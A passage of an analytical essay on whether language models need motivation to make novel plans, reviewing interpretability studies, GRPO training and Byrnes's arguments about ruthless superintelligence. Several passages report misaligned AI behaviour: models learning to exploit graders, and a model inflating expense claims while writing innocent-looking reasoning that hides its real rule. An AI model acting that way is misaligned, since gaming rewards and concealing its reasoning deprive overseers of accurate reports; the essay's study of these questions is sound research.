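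Brains can also fail to take the next step in a plan, a problem that many machines lack. One inert patient in Habib's review sat on a bench until after sunset, because nothing compels the brain to continue. A language model produces another token whenever the program running it executes another step. If the patients' main difficulty is in starting and continuing, software can solve it with a loop, and their inertia is weak evidence about whether a machine needs motivation. But the loop does not help the machine choose good thoughts, and that choice is what matters for the motivation claim.

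A machine does not have to acquire its habits of thought the way a person does. Habib traces human motivation to circuits that link emotion to action, and suggests that evolution kept these circuits because animals need them to survive. A text predictor did not evolve this way, and it might learn good habits of thought from people's writing instead.

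## Can a system trained only to predict text make new plans?

Pretraining is the hardest case for the claim that making novel plans requires goal-directed motivation, because it trains the model only to predict the next token and never rewards a plan for working. Nobody checks whether the plans in the training text are good. But a competent engineer's notebook usually continues with the next step of a competent plan, so a model that predicts the notebook well can write that step. If such a model wrote the forty pages on the microscope, it would have made a good plan without ever learning from the success or failure of its own plans.

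Pretraining favours looking ahead, because writers choose words to fit what they will write next. Suppose a text begins "Someone who handles financial records is". Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that relies only on "a" being more common than "an" might give "an" a probability of 0.2. If the text continues "an accountant", its penalty is 2.3 bits. A model that has already predicted "accountant" might give "an" a probability of 0.9, for a penalty of 0.15 bits. Training therefore strengthens whatever in the model anticipates the noun.

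### How observations become behaviour

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes attributes the abilities of LLMs to what he calls "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". When a model in pretraining is shown that the next letter is "a", it becomes more likely to print "a" in the same context. He thinks nothing like this happens in people. Hearing someone talk teaches a listener's brain to predict sounds, but talking requires commands to the muscles of the mouth, and there is no simple way to translate the predictions into those commands.

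According to Byrnes, people imitate each other because they want to, consciously or not, and that desire ultimately comes from reward. People are more likely to try skateboarding if they see someone they admire take it up, and less likely if they see someone they despise do so. A pretrained model has no such preference and continues either person's text by the same process.

Byrnes attributes 99% of an LLM's competence to imitation. He illustrates this with a hard mathematical proof, using numbers he says are partly made up. An untrained model would print the correct proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, and pretraining raises that to one in a thousand, or about 156 doublings. Later training raises it to 30%, or about eight more doublings, so pretraining supplies about 95% of the doublings in this example. Researchers dispute how much later training contributes in real models.

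However, counting doublings exaggerates how much of the planning comes from pretraining. An untrained model prints random tokens, so many of the 156 doublings would come from learning to produce English words, mathematical notation and the usual layout of a proof. A model that wrote fluent but invalid proofs would have gained those doublings too. The count is a reasonable measure of how much pretraining narrows the possible outputs, but it doesn't show which part of the training taught the model to find a proof's key idea.

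### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside models, have looked for direct evidence that language models plan ahead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have chosen a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it might have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that led there.

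To find out, the researchers built a stand-in for parts of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line about a powerful habit instead. They also injected an unrelated planned word, such as "green", into 25 randomly chosen poems. In 70% of cases, the model's line ended with the injected word.

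Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may sometimes improvise, or their stand-in for the model may have missed some features. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are the successes. In addition, Haiku was not trained only to predict text. Its training continued after pretraining, so the experiment can't show which stage taught it to plan its rhymes.

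The interventions matter because being able to read a future word from a model's internal state does not prove that the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A researcher could predict its later output from its internal state, but it needs no plan. Under their definition, a planned word must cause the model both to print that word later and to write something beforehand that prepares for it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes places in a model where a researcher can read the coming rhyme from places where replacing the internal state changes it.

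Hanna and Ameisen tested this with sentences like the one about financial records, using models from the Qwen-3 family. The smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Switching off that model's features for "accountant" made it worse at choosing "an". Smaller models that got the article wrong did better when the researchers made the same kind of feature five times as strong. When writing couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time, but the researchers found that even these models did not shape the line to suit the rhyme. The models had also had further training after pretraining.

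### Planning in models that have only had pretraining

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, compared two versions of Google's small Gemma-2-2B model. The base version had only had pretraining, while the other had also had instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They counted a feature as planning for a later word if it met two conditions:

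- The feature pushes the model towards that word, which does not appear in the prompt.
- Suppressing the feature early changes the next word and at least one word in between, and the later word never appears.

By this test, the tuned model improvised the carrot couplet. It ended its line with "a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. It did plan in some programming exercises. One exercise asked for the nth tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid n layers high:

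T(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6

Just before the tuned model opened the first bracket of this formula, a feature for the "2" in (n + 2) was already active. After the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a different, incorrect program.

The base model had the same plan, but also a competing one that pushed it towards a minus sign and the wrong formula 1 + 2(n − 1). When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. They concluded that instruction tuning refines planning that pretraining has already produced.

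The researchers could classify 24 of the 60 exercises they examined. The tuned model planned in 13 of these and improvised in the other 11. The base model solved 7 of the exercises in which the tuned model planned and all of those in which it improvised. But the researchers had chosen exercises that the tuned model could solve, so its perfect score means nothing, and the exercises that involved planning may simply have been harder. They also studied only one small model, using features that other researchers had extracted only from its base version.

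Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for planning in 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, including base and tuned versions of nearly all of them. In one test, which requires no access to the model's internals, they hid the first line of a couplet and asked the model to supply the missing last word of the second. If the writer had planned to rhyme with "brick", for example, the model might still complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick". Every model restored the right rhyme more often than chance, and larger and tuned models did better.

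They also changed the rhyme by altering the model's internal state at the end of the first line. Steering the brick couplet towards "-ain" produced "And stood for years, enduring sun and rain". In most models, this worked at the last word of the first line but not at the line break, so the change may have made the model misread what it had to rhyme with, without affecting any plan. The test with the hidden first line is stronger evidence of planning, because it shows that the words in between had set up the rhyme.

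In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for a plan at the line break in four base models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. He replaced the model's entire internal state there with the state from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He says the result limits the Haiku finding but does not refute it. It is also compatible with the results of Maar and colleagues, who found a strong effect at the line break only in two larger models, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. The effect appeared in the base versions of both models too.

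These studies make it likely that training on prediction alone can teach a model to work towards a word it has not yet written, which weakens the assumption that only reward can produce this behaviour. But the plans cover only one line of verse or code, and the model's training data contained a great many of both. The "rabbit" feature does a small part of what Byrnes attributes to motivation, in that it favours some words because of where they lead. Designing the microscope would also require the model to detect that an approach was failing, drop it and look for another.

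### Puzzles that are new to the model

One way to test whether a model can plan beyond its training text is to disguise a familiar puzzle. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, a tester could replace "block", "table" and "pick up" with nonsense words while keeping the rules the same. A system that works from the rules should do as well as before, while one that adapts remembered solutions should do worse. However, nonsense words make a puzzle harder for people too. And a model that passed would have found a plan with the same structure as many published ones, which is only a modest kind of novelty.

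Another way is to have a computer generate fresh puzzles and check the answers. Each puzzle specifies a starting situation, a goal and the permitted actions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 questions about such puzzles to models from three families. They then asked whether a single planning ability could explain which questions each model got right. Two abilities explained the results better, in a formula that multiplies them:

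P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Each θ is the model's level of one ability, each b is how much of that ability the question requires, and σ converts the difference into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on the first part and a 20% chance on the second has an 18% chance of answering correctly. Raising the 90% to 99% increases that chance only to about 20%.

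The first ability, called operational reasoning, is working out whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second, structural enumeration, is working out which situations are reachable at all and what every successful plan must achieve along the way. For the microscope, checking one step against the power budget would take operational reasoning, while seeing that every workable design needs a smaller laser would take structural enumeration. Larger models, and models that reasoned at length before answering, were better at operational reasoning but not much better at structural enumeration.

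Models also scored much higher when they judged a proposed answer than when they had to find one. On the hardest type of question, about which actions could ever become possible, they were right about 3% of the time when they had to produce the answer and 63% of the time when they only had to say yes or no, which is not far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. On an easier type, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 57% by reasoning step by step. It scored 70% when the researchers gave it a complete list of reachable situations, but only 35% when it had to write a program to produce the list.

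These results fit the idea that models learn individual planning moves more easily than they learn to survey the possibilities. But they are weak evidence about the limits of pretraining, because the models had all had further training and Huang and colleagues did not test the largest commercial systems. People would also struggle to list every reachable situation in their heads, so a model could fail these questions and still imitate people well. The programming exercises are better evidence about pretraining because one of the Gemma models had only been pretrained, but they require little novelty.

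### The sealed box

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes accepts that LLMs can sometimes go a small step beyond existing knowledge, as leading human experts do. In his thought experiment, LLMs in a sealed virtual world would have to do much more. They would have to match humanity, which has invented writing, science and industry since 30,000 BC without any training data from outside. He thinks today's LLMs could not do this, and argues that any system that could would have to be consequentialist.

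Models could store new knowledge as text and reread it, but Byrnes says that LLMs cope badly with large amounts of interconnected material unlike anything in their training. He therefore thinks they would have to keep training on their own discoveries. Something would then have to decide which ideas were worth training on.

Byrnes expects that if the models kept every idea they rated as correct, errors would accumulate until the whole project went wrong. For example, if each idea they keep has a 98% chance of being correct and a new theory depends on 50 of them, the chance that all 50 are correct is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A later theory built on several such theories would be even less likely to be correct.

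Byrnes concludes that the choice has to rest on some kind of ground truth, which in his view amounts to an objective for the system to maximise. He also expects pretraining to have less influence over time. If each century added as much training material as the models started with, the original human text would make up only 1/11 of the total after ten centuries. He expects the decent behaviour the models had copied from people to fade as well, and the pursuit of the objective to replace it.

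Some way of sorting good ideas from bad seems necessary, but that supports only the evaluation claim. In mathematics, a program that checks proofs can do some of the sorting without any motivation. It would also accept countless theorems that are true but pointless, so something would have to pick out the ones worth building on. A system that learned to do this from experience would have much of what Byrnes means by motivation. Such a system could still prefer theorems that make other proofs shorter, without caring about anything outside mathematics. The sealed box is therefore a fairly good argument for the motivation claim over very long periods, but a weak one for the outcome-goal claim.

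### Could a good enough imitator fill the box?

A commenter on the essay replied that people invent things, so a good enough imitator of people would too. Perfect imitators of early humans would eventually invent writing. Like humans, they would use consequentialism to choose which ideas to keep, but they would also have copied the social instincts that stop most people from being ruthless. The commenter argued that if LLMs in a box achieved less than humans in a box, it would be because they were bad imitators, not because imitation had reached its limit.

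Byrnes answered that LLMs copy what people know better than they copy how people learn. An LLM can imitate a person before or after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the learning in between in a way that carries over to new subjects. If it read the diaries of a thousand people who had spent a month on category theory, it would learn the subject and all the common beginners' mistakes. He does not think it would learn how to make sense of unfamiliar things well enough to invent a field of its own.

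The commenter suggested that note-taking might make up for this, and that competent adults who could remember only the last hour might still invent things if they wrote everything down. Byrnes thinks they would fail. He imagines a long line of people from a century before linear algebra existed, each of whom works on it for one hour and passes notes to the next. The subject has dozens of connected concepts, and nobody can learn them well enough in an hour to add anything. The example is persuasive about people, but an LLM can read a textbook's worth of notes in seconds. The two disagree about whether it can also build on them.

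Another commenter questioned whether the copied values would have to fade, because developers could keep training the model's character throughout. If that training made up a tenth of the material added each century, its share would never fall below a tenth, however long the box stayed shut. Byrnes had already said of such proposals that he doubts a decent character would survive unlimited learning from an objective that rewards something else.

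Byrnes's answer about Joe is a prediction about present LLMs, and better training on how people learn might prove it wrong. But even a perfect imitator would not be a clear counterexample to the claim that making novel plans requires motivation. The people it imitated were curious and ambitious, and they wanted their inventions to work. To reproduce everything those motives led them to do, the imitator might have to reproduce the motives in some form.

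### Borrowed motivation

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes writes that human-like desires, habits and beliefs "come along for the ride" when a model learns human-like behaviour, because they underlie that behaviour. On this reading, a predictor can plan without a motivation of its own by drawing on the motivation of the people whose writing it continues.

One possibility is that the model depends on motivation only through its training text. Engineers who wanted their instruments to work dropped bad ideas and wrote down the promising ones, and the model learned which kinds of step tend to follow which. If so, motivation is part of the history of a good plan, but the planner itself needs none, and the claim that making novel plans requires motivation is false of the system. This account works best for plans close to what engineers have already written. As a plan gets further from the training text,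 the model has fewer past choices to copy.

Alternatively, the model may have to represent the engineer's goal to predict what she will write. If she wants a sharper microscope and has just noticed that the laser is too big, the model can predict the next thirty pages only by keeping track of that goal and working out how to achieve it. Something in the model would then favour useful thoughts over useless ones until the notebook ended, as the "rabbit" feature does for one line of verse. The motivation claim would be true, but the motivation would belong to a character and change with the prompt, so the same model would work towards a telescope if it were given a telescope designer's notebook.

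A model that plans by imitating a writer's motives may also imitate other behaviour those motives cause. For example, an engineer who wants her microscope built may write to the director when he shelves it, so a model that continues her correspondence may write that letter too. The model could also copy her reluctance to check a power budget that might rule out her favourite design. What the model imitates depends on whose writing the prompt resembles, and a user who asks only for a good plan may not know whose that is.

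Users can exploit this by describing a successful author. If a prompt presents the text as the notebook of a team whose microscope broke the resolution record, the model should favour plans that would make such a record likely. This is a rough version of planning as inference, in which a program assumes success and infers which plan probably led to it. But the model has learned from reports of success that include press releases and fiction, and pretraining never tests whether a plan would work. The model may therefore favour a plan that sounds successful over one that would succeed.

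## How does reinforcement learning on reasoning work, and does it make a model want good plans?

Unlike pretraining, RL on reasoning checks whether a model's reasoning gets good results, so it is much closer to the learning from success and failure that Byrnes thinks novel planning needs. Whether it gives the model a motivation to plan well depends on what the training strengthens, which is easiest to see by following a single training step.

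### One training step

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used it to train the models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In RL, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model, and its actions are the tokens it writes.

Take the earlier calculus problem, in which the integral of f from 0 to x equals x² for every x. One step of GRPO handles it like this:

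1. The model writes several separate chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer.
2. A program compares each answer with the known one, f(x) = 2x, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The program calculates how much better or worse each chain did than its group. This number is the chain's advantage.
4. Training adjusts the model so that every token in a chain with a positive advantage becomes more likely in the same context, and every token in a chain with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

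The advantage of chain i, with reward rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes eight chains and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct chain has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

A correct chain gets a larger advantage when fewer of the sampled chains are correct. If only one of 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87, and each incorrect chain gets about −0.26. If all 16 are incorrect, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

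GRPO also limits how far one step can move the model. If a token in a correct chain had a probability of 0.20 and the limit is 20%, raising the probability above 0.24 brings no further gain in that step. A second term penalises the model for differing from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over a long run.

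At each training step, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, wrote 16 chains of reasoning for each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million chains over 10,400 steps. The rewards depended only on the final answer and a simple format, not on the reasoning. The model's accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work, tried alternatives and wrote "wait" before going back over an earlier step.

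DeepSeek warns against reading too much into language such as "wait", which can make the model seem to care about getting the answer right. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the company had people rewrite some of the reasoning chains in a conversational style and trained the model on the results, so the first-person tone was partly a product decision. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no such training, but its pretraining text included much mathematics and code in which people stop to correct themselves.

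### Useful and useless steps get the same credit

One of the two correct chains might begin by setting x to 0, which doesn't help, and then differentiate both sides and find the answer. GRPO gives the wasted step and the key step the same advantage, +1.73. A wrong chain might differentiate both sides correctly and then miscopy the answer. GRPO gives both of those steps an advantage of −0.58.

The useful steps can still come out ahead, because they appear in correct chains more often than in wrong ones. The table adds up the advantages of the chains in which each habit appears (the counts are invented, and the sum ignores differences in length):

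| Habit | Correct chains with it (of 2) | Wrong chains with it (of 6) | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiates both sides | 2 | 2 | +2.3 |
| Sets x to 0 first | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Restates the question twice | 2 | 2 | +2.3 |

Setting x to 0 makes no difference to success, so training gives it no net push. Restating the question twice is just as useless, but it happens to appear in both correct chains, so training strengthens it as much as the key idea. If that is luck, it should average out over many questions. But if the model tends to restate questions when it is about to work carefully, restating will keep coinciding with success, and training will keep strengthening it even though only the careful work helps.

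GRPO selects thoughts by their correlation with reward, whereas the motivation claim is about favouring thoughts that lead to good plans. When a useless habit accompanies a useful one, both correlate with reward, so GRPO selects the useless habit too.

### Grades for each step

Trainers can try to separate good steps from bad ones by grading every step. *DeepSeekMath* tested a version of GRPO in which a second model scored each step in a chain of reasoning. The algorithm normalises these scores across the group of chains sampled for the same question. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. If three steps have normalised scores of +1.0, −0.5 and +0.8, their tokens get advantages of +1.3, +0.3 and +0.8 respectively. The second step scored badly but still has a positive advantage because the third step scored well.

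DeepSeek did not grade the individual steps of R1's reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit a trained grader during long runs, and retraining the grader takes a lot of computing power. Other researchers are still working on the idea. For example, *GRPO-VPS* (2026) adds supervision of intermediate steps to GRPO.

The two kinds of reward encourage different dispositions. Rewarding the final answer reinforces any route that reaches it, including one that no grader would have recognised as promising, while grading each step reinforces whatever the grader judges to be good reasoning. In the microscope example, a grader that had never considered smaller lasers might penalise the key idea as a digression. Rewarding the final result would avoid that mistake, but only if somebody could check the result. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training questions because proofs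 are hard to verify, and a microscope design is harder to check than a proof.

### Where the value function went

Unlike Byrnes's design, in which a value function rates each thought as it occurs, GRPO has no separate value function. It waits until a chain is finished, then compares the chain's reward with the group's average to judge whether it did better than expected. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs many more samples per question because a chain's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others.

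An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model, the value function, to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished chain. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that this is difficult when a model often revises its work, because it is then hard to predict from the early part of a chain how it will end. For example, if a chain with no early mistakes succeeds 80% of the time and the model recovers from nine in ten early mistakes, a chain with an early mistake succeeds 72% of the time. The value function would have to detect a difference of only eight percentage points.

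DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse at a common setting that relies heavily on predictions of how unfinished chains of reasoning will turn out. It did almost as well as GRPO at a setting that relies on the actual final result and uses the predictions only as a baseline. The comparison covered one model and one set of problems, but it suggests that training a good reasoner doesn't require a separate running judgement of each thought.

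That doesn't refute Byrnes, because a model that writes "wait" after wrong steps but not after right ones must contain something that distinguishes them, and this could serve as a value function without being a separate part. PPO's second model doesn't match his description well either, since it guides training but isn't used when the finished model writes.

Byrnes's 2021 design keeps learning while in use, but a model trained with GRPO normally has fixed weights by the time people use it. If a prompt describes a new trick, the model can evaluate it using only the dispositions it already has and whatever it has written so far.

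### When does it pay to think?

A thought earns no reward and changes nothing outside the system, so it is not obvious why RL should reinforce thinking. Hanna and Corrado (2025) give a mathematical answer in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* "Model-free" means that nobody has built a world model or a search procedure into the system.

They start from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an RL problem, in which an agent's actions earn rewards and change its situation. They add thought states and thought actions. A thought action changes the agent's thought state, and therefore what the agent tends to do next, but it doesn't change the outside situation or earn a reward. They also assume that rewards are never negative, because an agent that faced only penalties could put them off forever by thinking.

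The first result is that an optimal agent never thinks. Future rewards lose value with each step of delay, so an agent that would do the right thing after thinking could do better by doing it immediately.

Thinking can still emerge on the way to the optimum. Suppose v(s, τ) is the reward the agent can expect in situation s with thought state τ, and a thought would change τ to τ′. Hanna and Corrado prove that the standard improvement step in RL will replace an outward action with that thought only if

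v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ)

So the starting policy must already do enough better after the thought than before it to make up for the delay. In one illustration, an agent in a corridor starts with two thought states, one in which it walks away from the goal and one in which it walks towards it. After one round of improvement, the agent has learned to switch thought states and then walk to the goal. After four rounds, it no longer switches when it is close to the goal, and after ten it walks there from anywhere without switching.

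This fits part of Byrnes's argument, because the agent selects thoughts for what they lead to. But the agent in the corridor can stop thinking once it is fully trained, because it has only ten squares to learn. No model could store the right response to every problem it might meet, so thinking would still help it with new ones.

To test whether language models meet the condition, Hanna and Corrado asked 11 of them to add five four-digit numbers, either immediately or after a text that gave the partial sums. All 11 did better with the partial sums. Accuracy rose from 0.9% to 95.2% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 0.3% to 28.5% for the model that scored lowest with partial sums. But the researchers wrote the partial sums themselves, which left the models only one addition to do. The test shows that good thoughts would help these models, but it doesn't show that the models would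 produce those thoughts on their own, which they must do before RL can reinforce them.

Their other experiment does include learning. On a five-by-five grid, an agent can move or output the letters A, B or C, which have no effect on the grid. The researchers first trained the agent to imitate a player that often output A and then went to the lower right corner, or output B and went to the upper left. They then used RL to teach it a new task, labelled C, in which it was rewarded only after visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left.

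An agent that could output letters learned the task much faster than an identical one that could not. Agents without the imitation stage learned nothing. The successful agent output A and went to the lower right corner, then output B and went to the upper left. It had learned to use these letters as thoughts that called up two old skills in a new order. The agent without letters learned slowly by using its moves as a substitute, since two or three moves downwards made it likely to continue towards the lower right corner.

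The result is a very modest kind of new plan. The agent learned from reward which thoughts to have and when, as the motivation claim implies it would, but one can just as easily describe the trained agent's behaviour as two well-timed habits.

### A network that learned to plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game through RL. The network can do several rounds of computation before each move, but its design includes no world model or planner.

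The researchers counted the network as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences and acted on them. To find the plans, they trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's internal state whether a box would later leave each square and in which direction. Together, these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. When the network was made to stand still for five steps at the start of a puzzle, the plans became better predictions of what it eventually did.

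They then built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and changed the network's plan by altering its internal state to represent the long route. When they altered the last layer, the player took the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of the same size. For routes along which the player pushed a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker. Bush and colleagues showed examples in which it planned an obvious route, encountered a problem and switched to a longer one. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, looked for a representation of each plan's value but did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not choose among plans by comparing their values.

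*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, traced how the network builds its routes and found something much like such a comparison. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A wall produces a negative signal, which spreads back along the route and erases it. When two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. The signals that make up a route therefore also act as its rating, which may be why a search for a separate rating found nothing.

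These findings are good evidence that reward alone can train a system to evaluate plans and use those evaluations to guide what it computes next. They also show that a value function can develop inside a policy. The network was trained to predict its future reward, but the ratings it uses to choose its routes are separate from that prediction.

The network also appears to delay some moves to give itself more time to plan. Each step lowers its score by 0.1 points, yet it sometimes walks in circles before a push it can't undo. Its plans changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a version that lost fewer points for standing still. This version stood still more often, but its total delay was the same, which suggests that the delay, rather than the walking, mattered to its performance.

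Its plans are new in the sense that A*'s routes can be new. The rules and the goal never change, so its planning is tied to a single goal, like that of the chess-trained MuZero. Still, it has not just memorised its training puzzles, which were ten squares wide. It solved a puzzle 40 squares wide after the researchers made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong.

### Motive or habit?

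One interpretation of these results is that RL gives a model a motivation to plan well. The Sokoban network drops bad routes and delays risky moves, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero rechecks doubtful steps. In both cases, something learned from reward favours computation that leads to success. That meets the motivation claim's definition without referring to feelings or to outcomes in the world.

The other reading is that training has strengthened a large collection of habits. This reading follows from Turner's argument that reward shapes a system without becoming its goal. Training reinforces whatever computation came before a reward, and the system need not want the reward or even represent it. In GRPO, for example, the model never reads the advantage of +1.73, which only sets the size and direction of a change to its weights. That change strengthens the model's tendency to differentiate both sides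 in problems like that one.

The Sokoban network is a small example of the same point, because reward made it quick without giving it a preference for being quick. The 0.1-point penalty for each step rewards short routes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's ratings of routes do not reflect length at all. Short routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner, before a longer route is complete. The researchers exploited this to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

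Turner's argument counts against Christiano's expectation that capable systems will most likely want reward, or something that regularly accompanied it, but the argument is weaker for systems that have information about how their training works. A language model's training data includes text about RL and graders, so the model could reason about what a grader would accept, and training would reinforce that reasoning whenever it raised the score. This is one way models learn to exploit their graders.

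The two readings also overlap. Turner's argument is mainly about whether a system wants reward, and it allows for a system acquiring other motivations. If the model's habits include checking whether an approach is working and changing it if it isn't, and the model does this in every subject, that habit differs little from a motivation to plan well. The remaining difference is that a motivation would make the model favour whatever thought currently helps, even one that never earned a reward, while a habit would make it favour thoughts like those that came before rewards, whether or not they help now.

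*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of a general disposition. The researchers trained a language model to decide at each turn whether to plan and, if so, to write down a series of actions with their predicted results. RL then lengthened the average plan by 22.8% but raised the share of turns with planning by only 2.0 percentage points. Rewards for correct answers had taught the model to look further ahead across mathematics, science, data analysis and web research. However, the model had first learned the format from 10,787 examples with written plans, RL also rewarded it for keeping to the format, and a longer plan isn't necessarily better.

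### Leftover reasoning

If training reinforces whatever accompanied success, some of a model's reasoning should be useless. The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that this is common, and compares such reasoning to vestigial organs. In its main example, trainers reward a model for approving or rejecting loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. The model learns the rule but keeps writing paragraphs about income and credit, and may never mention nationality.

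To test whether the reasoning mattered, a researcher made the trained model give its recommendation without reasoning first. The model followed the hidden rule 99.5% of the time with reasoning. Without reasoning, it did so 73.6% of the time with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that asked only for a recommendation. The essay concludes that the reasoning was mostly left over from training and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

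The conclusion is too strong for these numbers. If guessing would be right half the time, the model kept about 48% to 63% of its advantage over guessing when it had to answer immediately. The unfamiliar format might explain the loss, but the model might also have used information in its written reasoning.

A second finding from the loan experiments is more persuasive because it concerns the cause. The trainers rewarded approval of applicants with a positive net income under one rule and a negative net income under another. An untrained model that mentions income usually favours the richer applicant, so mentioning income correlates with correct answers under the first rule and wrong answers under the second. Across the rules tested, RL tended to make the model mention the relevant fact more often where doing so had originally correlated with correct answers, and less often where it had correlated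 with wrong ones. The net-push table predicts the same pattern. Under the second rule, training made the model mention income less often even though income determined the correct answer.

A commenter on the essay reported a similar case, in which a model learned to inflate expense claims while writing innocent reasoning. The model kept inflating claims even after the experimenter deleted the reasoning. But the commenter had not managed to produce a case where the hidden behaviour needed planning.

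Both tasks were simple enough for a model to answer in one pass, without writing out any steps. Long proofs are too complex for that, and Hanna and Corrado's partial sums made a large difference even to five-number additions. The essay's guess is that on harder problems, a model might write out 20 steps when it needs only four, with each pass covering five of them. If so, the written steps would still contain a working plan, along with some redundant ones.

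Another commenter expected most leftover reasoning to disappear if training penalized length, and the essay agrees that it probably would. This weakens the case that the leftover reasoning is habit, because a model motivated to answer well would have no reason to drop extra words without such a penalty. Useless reasoning is evidence against that motivation only when it uses up something the model needs, such as limited space or time, or leads to worse answers. DeepSeek reports that R1 generally writes less on easy problems than on hard ones, as a model that adjusted its effort to the task would, but still reasons excessively about some simple questions.

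### Telling the readings apart

A better test would make a well-rewarded habit harmful. Suppose training has taught the microscope planner to check power budgets early, because early checks usually save work. The experimenters could then give it an instrument whose power budget can't be calculated until the design is nearly complete. A planner with only the habit would keep returning to the check and writing useless estimates, while one motivated to plan well should put the check off once it proves unhelpful, without further training.

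The reverse test would give the model a useful idea that it has never been rewarded for using. Experimenters could describe an invented mathematical trick in the prompt, along with some problems where it helps and others where it misleads. If the model tried the trick, found out where it worked and then used it only there, habits specific to known tricks could not explain the result. A general habit of trying things out could explain it, but such a habit is nearly what Byrnes means by a motivation. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have lacked the ability to judge the trick well.

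Researchers could also look inside the model, as they did with Sokoban. Suppose one internal signal rose when a line of thought was going well, in both calculus and optics, and lowering it made the model abandon good approaches in both subjects. That would be strong evidence for a general motivation. Finding a different signal for each subject would favour the view that the model had learned habits. Taufeeque and colleagues traced such signals in a small network that plays one game, but they consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, pursue a goal internally.

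## Does reinforcement learning add planning ability or bring out what was there?

RL can reinforce a line of reasoning only after the model has written it. A model that learns from reward to differentiate both sides of an equation must first have tried doing so before it was rewarded for it. If the pretrained model could already write every plan that the reasoning model can, the planning ability came from pretraining, and RL only made those plans more likely. That would weaken Byrnes's argument that a novel planner has to learn from its own successes and failures. His argument would be stronger if RL leads to plans that the pretrained model would almost never have written.

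It is hard to say what counts as a new ability here, because a language model gives every token some probability and would eventually produce any plan if given unlimited attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines capability expansion as solving at least one problem that the base model (the model before RL) cannot solve with any number of attempts. The paper contrasts this with an efficiency improvement, where both models can solve a problem but the RL-trained one does so more reliably. Almost no training could meet the literal definition of capability expansion unless the sampling method discards unlikely tokens. In practice, researchers usually give each model a few hundred attempts and treat any problem it never solves as beyond its ability.

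### Counting what a model can solve in many attempts

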